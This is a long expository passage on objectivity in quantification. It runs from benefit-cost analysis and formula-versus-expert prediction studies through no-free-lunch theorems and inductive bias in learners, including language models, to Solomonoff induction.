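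The Flood Control Act of 1936 wrote the comparison into law, allowing the federal government to take part in a flood-control scheme if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. Spending grew enormously, and so did opposition. Electricity companies complained that the Corps had overstated the value of power from its dams by ignoring how demand varies over the day. Railways, which competed with canals for freight, sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. These opponents won few of the disputes, as Porter notes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a figure as its engineers' best judgment.

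Other agencies did more damage. Both the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was to depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or flood control. Each agency measured the benefits by its own method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

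In 1946 the agencies formed a joint subcommittee to find "mutually acceptable" procedures. It published them as the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950), commonly called the Green Book. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Water-Pollution Control in the United States*, Hammond (1961) judged that the effort had stalled. No agency would give up a practice that produced "satisfactory" ratios, meaning those above one.

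They could keep disagreeing because the facts did not determine several of the quantities:

- Freight. The benefit of a waterway is the tonnage it carries multiplied by the saving per ton, as Resources for the Future's *Waterway Criteria* explains. The saving depends on what shippers would otherwise pay, and a railway may cut its rates once a canal opens.
- Labour. In 1934 a federal committee recommended counting the benefit of giving work to people who would otherwise be idle at public expense. When everyone has a job, the same wages are simply a cost.
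- Recreation. Hammond thought the least bad method was to imagine an admission fee and multiply it by the number of visitors who would still come. He preferred to leave recreation out.
- Cleaner water. If a dam diluted sewage downstream, analysts credited it with what a treatment plant would have cost. But this values clean water at exactly the cost of cleaning it, so treatment could never be worth more than its price.

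The discount rate matters even more. Economists count a benefit next year as worth less than the same benefit today, and the discount rate sets how much less. With a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. The Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* reported that in 2016 each Corps project had two benefit-cost ratios. The Corps planned projects using 3.125 percent, which came from a formula based on long-term government bond yields. The White House used 7 percent, a figure meant to reflect returns on private investment, to choose which projects to put in its budget.

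Suppose a levee costs $100 million today and prevents $5 million of flood damage a year for fifty years, the period the Corps typically uses. At a discount rate of 3.125 percent, the benefits are worth about $126 million now, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.26. At 7 percent they are worth about $69 million, a ratio of 0.69. The levee is worth building only at the lower rate, even though the facts about the river are the same in both calculations. The White House also largely excluded projects with a ratio below 2.5, and to reach that at 7 percent the levee would have to prevent about $18 million of damage a year.

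Some economists favor a low discount rate because public works last a long time and should serve later generations, while others reply that the money could earn more elsewhere. Two clerks who apply the bond formula will get the same rate, but that doesn't show whether bonds are the right basis for it.

### What discretion costs

Porter's history explains why institutions adopt rules but doesn't show whether the rules work. An agency may adopt a method to protect itself and still make better decisions with it. Porter doesn't call quantification false, and in an interview with Florin in *The Greatest Number*, he makes a case for rules himself. If a few officials could award welfare payments by their own sense of need, they might well favour the suffering they saw close to them. People they regarded as different would do especially badly, even if nobody meant them harm.

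Britain has relied more on the discretion of trusted officials. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, partly blames this habit for the mad cow disease epidemic, during which a complacent government failed to create a database of affected cattle and herds.

These examples show that discretion can go wrong, but not how often. Estimating that requires comparing experts' predictions with a rule's predictions across many cases, with both based on the same information.

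### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared expert judgment with formulas. In clinical prediction a person looks over the evidence and forms an impression, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the same evidence. Meehl found that formulas did better at predicting outcomes such as how faculty would rate graduate students. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies on a wide range of outcomes in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the formula was almost always as good or better.

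In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled the results of many studies of human health and behaviour in a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. They found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than people on average. The formulas substantially outperformed people in fewer than half of the studies (33 to 47 percent, depending on the analysis). That is a modest advantage, but a formula is usually much cheaper than a panel of experts, so there is a case for using it even when the two are equally accurate.

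The psychologist Robyn Dawes went further and showed that a formula can predict better than experts even if its weights are not statistically fitted. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study of 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. Faculty rated the students some years after admission, and Dawes compared these ratings with predictions based on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of each student's college. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship between prediction and outcome, and 1 means a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, although Dawes could use just 23 of the students for that comparison. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38, and one that gave the three measures equal weight reached 0.48.

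Weighting measures equally requires a common scale, because otherwise a test score in the hundreds would far outweigh a grade average between 0 and 4. The usual method is to subtract each measure's average from its values, divide by the standard deviation (how widely the values spread), and then add up the results.

Dawes reported correlations for five tasks. The "copied" formulas in the table imitate the weights that each judge seemed to use. The "random" formulas have randomly drawn weights, but every measure still counts in the sensible direction, so higher grades, for example, always help.

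| What was predicted | Human judges | Copied | Random | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

### Why crude formulas do well

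A formula always gives the same answer to the same case, but people often don't. An admissions officer may mark an applicant down because the previous file was brilliant, or because it is nearly lunchtime. Suppose an officer's scores are the sum of a sensible formula and random variation, each with equal variance. Their correlation with the outcome is then 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what the formula alone would achieve. The Illinois judges did slightly worse than this. Their correlation was 0.33, about 66 percent of the 0.50 achieved by formulas fitted to their own judgments.

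Consistency is only part of the explanation, since formulas with random weights did about as well as formulas copied from the judges. If the judges had known a great deal about how heavily to weight each measure, the copied formulas should have done better than the random ones. Their contribution was knowing which measures to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

Exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same measures produce similar rankings. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated measures on a common scale, the totals *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights also reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that it takes 15 or 20 cases per measure for fitted weights to outperform equal weights. With 861 psychiatric patients and eleven test scores, the fitted formula outperformed equal weights, 0.46 to 0.34.

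In another study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on their coded observations did. The doctors noticed what mattered but combined it poorly. The kind of trained judgment that the Gibbses taught for brain recordings is therefore compatible with Meehl's finding, because the formula can be used only if someone can read the biopsies.

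The comparisons are limited because the experts and the formulas work from the same codable information. A doctor who notices that a patient has stopped washing may know something that the formula has no variable for. The formulas are also not always accurate in absolute terms. A dean told Dawes that a correlation of 0.4 was no great improvement on 0.2, since "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that explaining 16 percent of the variation in an outcome is better than explaining 4 percent, and that much of the rest may be unpredictable.

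### What people still choose

A formula that gives consistent answers still contains its makers' judgments, which they made once, in advance, instead of anew for each case. Dawes insisted that people choose the variables, and the Oregon study shows four other choices.

Someone has to decide which outcome matters. Dawes thought that a graduate school would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", which nobody had defined precisely and which would take twenty years to observe. So the study used faculty ratings as a proxy. A student who impresses professors will not necessarily do original work, and a formula that predicts the ratings well will reproduce the professors' usual oversights.

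How accurate a formula appears can depend on when researchers measure the outcome. Dawes also predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. The correlation was 0.40 in Oregon but 0.81 in a Texas study, perhaps because the Texas couples rated their happiness after keeping count. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, warns anyone who tries this to ask about happiness first, since one woman decided to divorce after looking at her totals.

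The choice of population can decide who gets in. Dawes mentions one applicant with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.4 for grades and 100 for test scores. The first applicant then leads by 0.7 standard deviations on the test and trails by 1.0 on grades, so the second wins. If the school compares the same two applicants with a group whose test scores have a standard deviation of only 50, the lead on the test grows to 1.4 and the first applicant wins under the same formula.

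Finally, someone has to set a cut-off. Dawes knew of four universities that used a formula to screen applicants, and all of them went back to human judgment for those above the cut-off. The Corps set its cut-off at a ratio of one, and the White House set its at 2.5.

In 1974, Denver's police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, but civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what criteria a bullet should be judged on, and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each one. The policymakers chose stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The city adopted the bullet this method selected, which had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure people.

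Equal weights were less neutral than they look, because the ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost identical, and counting both gave harm about twice the weight of stopping power. If the policymakers had treated the two as one consideration, equal weights would have given harm and stopping power half each. The compromise probably succeeded because the new bullet beat the old one on every count and so gave each side something it wanted, and few political questions have such an option.

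By this reference's working test, "any two clerks who apply this formula to the same file get the same score" is a well-defined target. It is close to what Porter says people hope for from an objective measurement, which is that any two experts would reach the same result. But a formula with a badly chosen proxy also meets this target. It will make the same mistake about every applicant, whereas the mistakes of several independent judges may partly cancel out.

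### Why people accept or refuse a formula

People have often declined to use formulas even when the formulas were accurate. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried one that diagnosed psychiatric patients better than clinicians did, but dropped it because it made obvious errors. In 1970 Dawes proposed a points system for deciding which departments at Oregon should lose fellowships. Colleagues told him "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that making the cuts by intuition was politically and ethically impossible. Porter's thesis would predict this change of mind, since the evidence for formulas was the same but the committee now had to justify the cuts to the departments that lost fellowships.

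Criminal courts are under similar pressure. In *Algorists Dream of Objectivity*, Galison describes how a team led by Anne Milgram, a former attorney general of New Jersey, sought an "objective measure of risk" to guide judges. The team wanted to predict whether a defendant would commit a new crime, commit a violent one, or return to court. These outcomes are separate, since a defendant who often misses hearings may never have hurt anyone. Milgram wanted judges to combine the measure with their own judgment, so the plan paired a mechanical record with a trained reader, as hospitals do with X-rays.

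The sociologist Angèle Christin's *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) applies Daston and Galison's three ideals of scientific image-making to disputes about algorithms in expert fields. The comparison helps separate complaints that are easy to confuse. A programmer who deletes odd cases to get a cleaner pattern is correcting the data as Albinus corrected his skeleton. A court that forbids judges to depart from a score wants mechanical objectivity, while one that trains them to interpret it wants trained judgment. Evidence that scores are consistent would reassure the first court, but would not show whether the second court's judges interpret them well.

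Christin also compared criminal courts with newsrooms and found surprising similarities (Stanford News, 2017). Newsroom managers installed software that tracks each article's visitors, reading time and likes. Even if these figures are exact, an editor still has to decide whether popularity is a good proxy for journalistic quality. *Trained Judgements Artificial Intelligence, Epistemic Tensions and the Production of Scientific Objectivity* (2024) examines how the ways of working built into AI tools conflict with existing professional norms in radiology and prehistoric archaeology.

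When people do follow a machine, its apparent impartiality is only one possible reason. A judge who follows a risk score may think it accurate, fear blame for ignoring it, or lack time to assess each case closely. Someone who accepts a chatbot's account of a political dispute may also have reasons other than its apparent impartiality. To isolate the effect of impartiality, a researcher could give everyone the same advice with the same record of accuracy, and vary both whether it seems to come from a person or a machine and whether the person seems to have a stake in the answer. If Porter's explanation applies to individuals as well as agencies, people should prefer the machine most strongly when they suspect the human adviser of taking sides.

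## Why a learner without inductive bias learns nothing

Dawes had to choose which measures went into his formulas and what the formulas should predict. A program that learns from examples seems to need fewer such choices, because its makers supply the data and the program finds the rule. If the data alone determined the rule, nobody's judgment would affect the result, and enough examples would make a machine objective.

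Any finite set of examples fits many rules that give different predictions for the next case, which philosophers call underdetermination. A learner therefore needs something besides the examples to choose among these rules, and its preference for one rule over the others is its inductive bias.

David Hume raised this problem in 1748, when he asked what entitles anyone to expect the sun to rise tomorrow. It has always risen so far, but there would be no contradiction if it stopped. We can't justify the expectation by arguing that nature will stay regular because it has been regular in the past, since that argument relies on the kind of inference Hume was questioning.

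In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman added a second puzzle. Call a stone "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one dug up in 2100 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains that this adds to Hume's puzzle because even someone who knew for certain that past patterns continue would not know which of the patterns to extend, and there are always several.

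### A learner that can only remember

In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalizations other than their fit with the training examples. A program with no bias would have to keep every rule that fits. For any new case, half of those rules would give one answer and half the other. The program could not break the tie by favouring simpler or more plausible rules, since that would be a bias. Like a lookup table, it could classify only the cases it had already seen.

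Mitchell did not think of bias as a defect. He recommended that researchers describe their programs' biases as explicitly as they describe their data, and he considered knowledge of the subject a good source of bias.

"Free of inductive bias" passes this reference's working test for a well-defined target. It specifies a standard, a lookup table meets it, and testers can confirm this by checking that the program gives no answer to new cases. But nobody wants such a program, and no system can be free of inductive bias and also give useful answers to new questions.

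### Five bowls of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone learning to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and has a strong smell or none. These three yes/no features give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules for labelling all eight, and exactly one of them is correct.

Suppose the learner has tried five kinds:

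| Temperature | Colour | Smell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Dull | None | Not tasty |
| Cold | Bright | Strong | Not tasty |
| Hot | Dull | Strong | Tasty |
| Hot | Bright | None | Tasty |
| Cold | Dull | Strong | Not tasty |

These results rule out 248 of the 256 labellings. The eight that remain agree about the five bowls above and cover every possible combination of answers for the other three (T stands for tasty and N for not tasty):

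| Untried bowl | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, bright, no smell | N | N | N | N | T | T | T | T |
| Hot, dull, no smell | N | N | T | T | N | N | T | T |
| Hot, bright, strong smell | N | T | N | T | N | T | N | T |

Each untried bowl is tasty in four of the eight labellings. Most people who see the results will guess that hot oatmeal is tasty and cold oatmeal is not, which is labelling 4. This guess gets all three untried bowls right if labelling 4 is true. It gets two right in three of the other labellings, one right in another three, and none right in labelling 5. Across the eight labellings, that makes 12 correct answers out of 24, or 50 percent.

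A learner who drew the opposite conclusion from the same results, and predicted that hot oatmeal would be bad from now on, would also average 50 percent. So would someone who always answered "tasty" or tossed a coin. Any prediction for an untried bowl is right in four labellings and wrong in four, however the learner arrived at it.

A learner that works with probabilities does no better if it treats all the labellings alike. Its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before it sees the data, is 1/256 for each labelling. After five bowls, the eight surviving labellings have a probability of 1/8 each. Four of them label any given untried bowl tasty, so the chance that it is tasty is still 1/2.

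Any other labels for the five bowls would give the same result. Even if all five had been delicious, eight labellings would remain, and each untried bowl would be delicious in four of them. A person who had enjoyed all five bowls would expect to enjoy the sixth, but this learner would still put the chance that it is delicious at one half.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give the general form of this count for any number of inputs and labels. With *n* possible inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* inputs already seen, *k*^(*n* − *m*) functions still fit the data. For each unseen input, exactly *k*^(*n* − *m* − 1) of them give any particular label. Every label therefore has a chance of 1/*k*, the same as before the learner saw any data.

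### How a restriction lets learning begin

Now suppose the learner assumes that taste depends on at most one feature. This leaves eight rules: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each feature, such as "tasty if hot" and "tasty if cold". Researchers call a set of candidate rules a hypothesis class.

The first bowl in the table, cold and dull with no smell, was not tasty, which leaves four of the eight rules. The second leaves two, "never tasty" and "tasty if hot". The third leaves only "tasty if hot". The learner can now predict whether any bowl it hasn't tried is tasty. The fourth and fifth bowls test this rule, because either could have contradicted it.

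The restriction is an assumption that the data can contradict. Five bowls have 32 possible sets of results. Only eight of these fit a one-feature rule, so any of the other 24 would show the learner that its assumption was wrong. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) says, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless." This applies to a learner that admits all 256 labellings, which can never discover such an error because every set of results fits some of them.

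The check is incomplete, though. If hot oatmeal is tasty except when it is both bright and strong-smelling (labelling 3), the five results are the same as before. The learner will then be wrong about the last untried bowl, and it can't detect the error from the results it has seen.

A learner can favour some rules without ruling out any labelling. Suppose it gives half its prior probability to the eight one-feature rules, divided equally, and spreads the other half evenly over all 256 labellings. Before any results, the chance that a hot, dull bowl with no smell is tasty is one half. After the five results, it is 90 percent, whereas under the uniform prior it stays at one half. The learner has drawn a conclusion from the evidence, and could still revise it if later bowls contradicted it.

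The number of examples a learner needs depends on the size of its class of rules. Suppose a class of *H* rules contains one that is always right, and the learner picks any rule that fits all its examples. By a standard result in learning theory, ln(*H*/*δ*)/*ε* random examples are enough to keep its error rate at or below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For a class of 1,000 rules, 100 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 10 percent with 95 percent confidence. For a class of a million rules, 169 are enough. But twenty yes/no features give about a million possible inputs, and for the class of all possible labellings of those inputs, the formula gives more than seven million examples, several times the number of inputs.

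But a small class helps only if it contains a good rule. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David divide a learner's error into approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the error of the best rule in the class, which no amount of data can reduce. Estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong rule because the examples were too few or unrepresentative. Enlarging the class tends to lower the approximation error and raise the estimation error. In one of their exercises, the choice is whether to predict heart attacks from blood pressure and body mass alone, or from age, exercise and income as well. The shorter list is probably safer with records of a few dozen patients, and the longer one with records of a million.

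A small class isn't necessarily the right one, either. Ebtekar and colleagues consider functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic that wraps around at 19 as a clock does at 12. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. The obvious rule, *x*, gives 0. The rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits the three examples, but gives 9. The first rule belongs to the class of straight lines, and the second to a class of cubics that all begin with *x*³ − 4*x*². Each class has 361 members. A learner cannot tell from the three examples alone which class was rigged to fit them, even if most readers suspect the cubics. Goodman's emeralds likewise cannot show that "green" is a better word than "grue". The next section is about whether simplicity can settle such cases.

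### The averaged theorem

Mathematicians call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (Schaffer, 1994) proved that a learner that does better than chance in some situations must do worse than chance by the same amount in others. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that any two learning algorithms have the same average error over all possible problems. For yes/no labels, the average error is one half, as in the oatmeal example.

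This holds only under certain conditions. The first is that errors are counted only on inputs outside the training set. If the five bowls already tried counted too, a learner that remembered them would average 6.5 correct answers out of 8, while one that guessed every time would average 4. Memory therefore gives a learner an advantage without inductive bias, but only on the cases it remembers.

The equivalence also requires all-or-nothing scoring. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert noted that it fails for other measures, such as squared error. Suppose "tasty" counts as 1 and "not tasty" as 0. A learner that always predicts either 0 or 1 has an average squared error of 0.5 on untried bowls, while one that always predicts 0.5 has an average of 0.25. The second learner is better on average by this measure, but it has learned nothing about oatmeal, because it makes the same prediction for every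 bowl, whatever the data.

The theorem also weights every possible problem equally. In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao and colleagues (1995) accepted Schaffer's proof but objected that adding up performance this way matters only in a uniformly random universe.

Researchers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation. They hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the one that does best on the part they held back. Wolpert inferred from the averaged theorem that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method that does worst, works just as well when averaged over all possible problems. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) grants that it is hard to construct a problem on which anti-cross-validation wins, and that no real scientist would want to use it. He concludes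 that cross-validation depends on an assumption about the world that hardly anyone disputes but nobody has managed to write down.

AI developers depend on the same assumption. When a company reports that a model scored well on questions that were not in its training data, readers take the score as evidence of how the model will do on other such questions. That is reasonable, but it is still the kind of inference from past cases to new ones that Hume asked about.

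### The worst-case theorem

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different theorem, which gives no weights to problems at all. Take any learner that has to answer yes or no, and let it train on fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a problem with these two properties:

- Some rule solves the problem perfectly.
- With a probability of at least 1/7, the learner ends up with a rule whose error rate is at least 1/8.

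The error rate here includes inputs the learner has already seen. A perfect rule exists, so noise in the data does not explain the errors. Another learner would succeed on the same problem, such as one that always outputs that rule regardless of its training data.

The proof extends the oatmeal count. Suppose the learner gets *m* examples, and consider every possible labelling of a set of 2*m* inputs. The examples cover at most half of these inputs. For any input they miss, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so the learner makes the same prediction for that input under both and is wrong under exactly one. Its average error on the missed inputs is therefore 1/2. These make up at least half of the set, so its average error over the whole set is at least 1/4.

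If the average over the labellings is at least 1/4, then the learner's expected error is at least 1/4 on at least one labelling. Let *p* be the probability that the learner's error on that labelling is 1/8 or more. Its expected error is then at most *p* + (1 − *p*)/8. For this to reach 1/4, *p* must be at least 1/7.

The proof averages over all labellings but does not assume that they are equally likely. If the average height in a school class is 150 centimetres, at least one pupil is 150 centimetres tall or more, regardless of which pupil the teacher is likely to call on. In the same way, the average over labellings only shows that there is a problem on which the learner does badly. This makes the theorem harder to dispute than the averaged theorem but also weaker, because it doesn't show that such problems are common or that the learner will ever meet one.

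The guaranteed worst-case error rises as the examples cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. If there are at least *k* times as many inputs as examples, then on some problem the learner's expected error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2*k*). For *k* = 10 this is 45 percent, close to guessing. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the worst-case theorem.

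Similar results hold for learners that see an endless stream of data. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a machine that predicts the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. If each digit is the opposite of what the machine predicts, the machine is always wrong, even though the sequence follows a definite rule and a second machine could predict it perfectly. The same method defeats the second machine, so there is no best one. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves results of this kind for several definitions of success. For every learning method, there is either another that succeeds on more sequences or an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first one fails. None of these proofs requires assumptions about how likely each sequence is.

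### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to sequences of problems, so a learner can't get its bias from experience alone. Suppose the learner has completely solved a hundred earlier problems, each with eight inputs and two possible labels. The next problem has 256 possible solutions, and if every sequence of problems is equally likely, all 256 are still equally likely. A cook who has made many dishes knows that temperature often matters, and brings that knowledge to oatmeal. But this experience helps only if new dishes tend to resemble old ones, and the cook must already be disposed to expect that.

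Evolution also needs an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a vast population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 possible situations. One situation arises each day, and the creatures that respond wrongly die. After three days, every survivor has responded correctly three times. But if the original population contained every possible set of responses in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to a new situation on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection improves responses to new situations only if the original population was uneven in a helpful way, perhaps because simple mechanisms arise more often than complicated ones.

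A learner can still revise most of its biases. The oatmeal learner with the mixed prior would stop favoring one-feature rules if enough bowls contradicted them. But it has to start with some bias, which must come from its makers, its materials or chance.

### The inductive biases of a language model

Language models constantly receive inputs that were not in their training data. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 50,000 of them. There are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of them. Models still often answer new questions well, so they must have inductive biases that suit human language. Developers choose some of these biases deliberately and inherit others without noticing.

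Some inductive biases come from the architecture, the model's basic design. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models to measure the effect of one component, the activation function. This is a curve that determines how strongly a unit in the network responds to its input. They first let the network adjust these curves while it learned one kind of text. Then they froze the curves, which took only 128 numbers to describe, and trained new models from scratch with them.

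On all seven datasets, which included web text, computer code and school mathematics, curves tuned to the same kind of data did better than the standard ones. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language. Two models trained on the same text can therefore learn different amounts from it because 128 numbers differ. The models had at most 120 million parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the effect may be different in models of commercial size. An earlier paper, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), found that models of computer code gained more from this tuning than models of ordinary language.

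Tokenization, the way a program cuts text into tokens, also affects what a model can learn easily. If "1234" is a single token, the model has to learn separately how it relates to "1235", but the relation is easier to find when the numbers are split into digits. Teney and colleagues found that curves tuned to text split into single characters gave no benefit on other language datasets.

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training, adds another inductive bias. A large network can usually fit the same training text with many different parameter settings, and these settings give different answers to new prompts. The setting that training reaches depends on the parameters' starting values and on how the optimizer updates them.

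Even a model's random starting weights bias its predictions. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens to untrained models. One small model predicted a single token 58.5 times as often as it would have by choosing evenly at random from the vocabulary. In a larger model, the most common prediction changed when the researchers used different random starting weights. The bias was far weaker in a model with a different design, but where it was strong, enough of it survived training for Li and colleagues to tell apart models that differed only in their starting weights.

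Strictly, an inductive bias is a preference among rules that fit the same data, so the mixture of training data is a bias only in a looser sense. But developers train language models in stages, and what a model first learns from the web, books and code works like a prior, shaping how it generalizes from the much smaller set of examples that comes later.

Preference training by human raters is where inductive bias bears most directly on objectivity. Suppose raters reward a model for giving both sides on inheritance tax and for giving one answer on the shape of the Earth. At least two rules fit these ratings:

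- Give both sides when the question is about values.
- Give both sides when the main political parties disagree.

Inheritance tax meets both descriptions and the shape of the Earth meets neither, so the ratings fit both rules. On new questions, a model that learned the rule about values would give both sides on whether slavery was wrong, while one that learned the rule about parties would give both sides on whether people are warming the climate, at least in a country where the parties disagree about that. The developer can collect ratings on slavery and climate too, but other rules will fit the larger set and disagree about some further question. Even if the raters all agree, their ratings don't determine what objectivity requires in cases they haven't seen.

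### What the theorems leave open

Some inductive biases are still better than others, because how well a learner does depends on how closely its biases match the problems it actually meets. A bias towards one-feature rules may work well for oatmeal and fail for chess, and people can find out by trying it. Wolpert, who proved the averaged theorem, also rejects the idea that all biases are equally good. He says he uses the equal weighting to prove results, not to recommend believing in it.

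Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further in defending ordinary methods. They argue that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as if it takes in only data. Most standard algorithms also take in a model, such as a hypothesis class the user chose for the problem. Although nobody can prove that this class is right for every problem, learning theorists can prove that, once it is chosen, picking the rule with the fewest errors on the examples is a better policy than picking the rule with the most. This separates the proof, which everyone can check, from the choice of class, which requires knowledge of the subject.

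The theorems also don't show that any inductive bias is political. They would hold in a world with no politics, and the preferences they require can be as non-political as a preference for straight lines. The token a model favours when asked to pick one at random probably has no effect on how it describes a tax cut, but the rule it learned from raters about when to give both sides very likely does. To find out which biases affect political answers, researchers have to change one bias, keep everything else the same, and compare what the models write about taxes or abortion.

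## Whether any inductive bias is the neutral one

Someone who wants machines to be objective can accept that every learner needs an inductive bias but argue that one bias is neutral. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. People who disagree about politics might still agree to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the same facts. If they also had to agree on which explanation is simpler, a developer could build in that preference without taking anyone's side.

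In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed a measure of simplicity that seemed not to depend on taste. They treated a description as a computer program and measured its length. Solomonoff based a method of prediction on this measure, now called Solomonoff induction, which its supporters regard as an ideal for all learners to approximate.

### Simplicity as program length

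The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of zeros and ones is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The program runs on a universal machine, which, like an ordinary computer, can carry out any computation given suitable instructions. A million ones in a row have a low complexity because a short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, since no program that prints it is much shorter than one that contains the whole record. Most strings are like the coin tosses, and at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

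To get from complexity to prediction, imagine feeding a universal machine coin tosses as if they were a program. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, defines Solomonoff's prior for a string *x* as the probability that the machine's output starts with *x*. A particular program of length *ℓ* comes up with probability 2^(−*ℓ*), so the prior is a sum over programs:

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*))

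The sum covers every program *p* that has no superfluous bits at the end and makes the machine print *x* first. A ten-bit program adds 1/1,024 and an eleven-bit program half as much. After seeing *x*, the learner divides *M*(*x*1) by *M*(*x*) to get the chance that the next digit is 1. Even long programs count a little, so the learner never discards an explanation that fits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents this as reconciling Occam with Epicurus, who advised keeping every explanation consistent with the evidence.

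Sterkenburg (2026) derives a strong guarantee for this method in *Solomonoff Induction*. If a 100-bit program generates an endless sequence, *M* gives every opening stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100). The log loss of a prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that came next. These losses add up to at most 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. A prediction that gave the correct digit a probability of one half or less has a loss of at least one bit, so the learner can make at most 100 such predictions. The learner doesn't have to be given the program. If the sequence is random but a program can calculate its probabilities, the learner's predictions converge to those probabilities with probability one.

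Nobody can run this method, because no program can calculate *M*. For any computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the one the predictor predicts. A predictor that succeeds on all computable sequences therefore can't be computable.

### The case for a universal bias

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, proposed Solomonoff's prior as a universal bias to replace the equal weighting of problems in the averaged no-free-lunch theorem. The prior favours problems with some structure, but in their view it favours no kind of structure over another. The problems it gives little weight to resemble coin tosses, which no learner could predict anyway.

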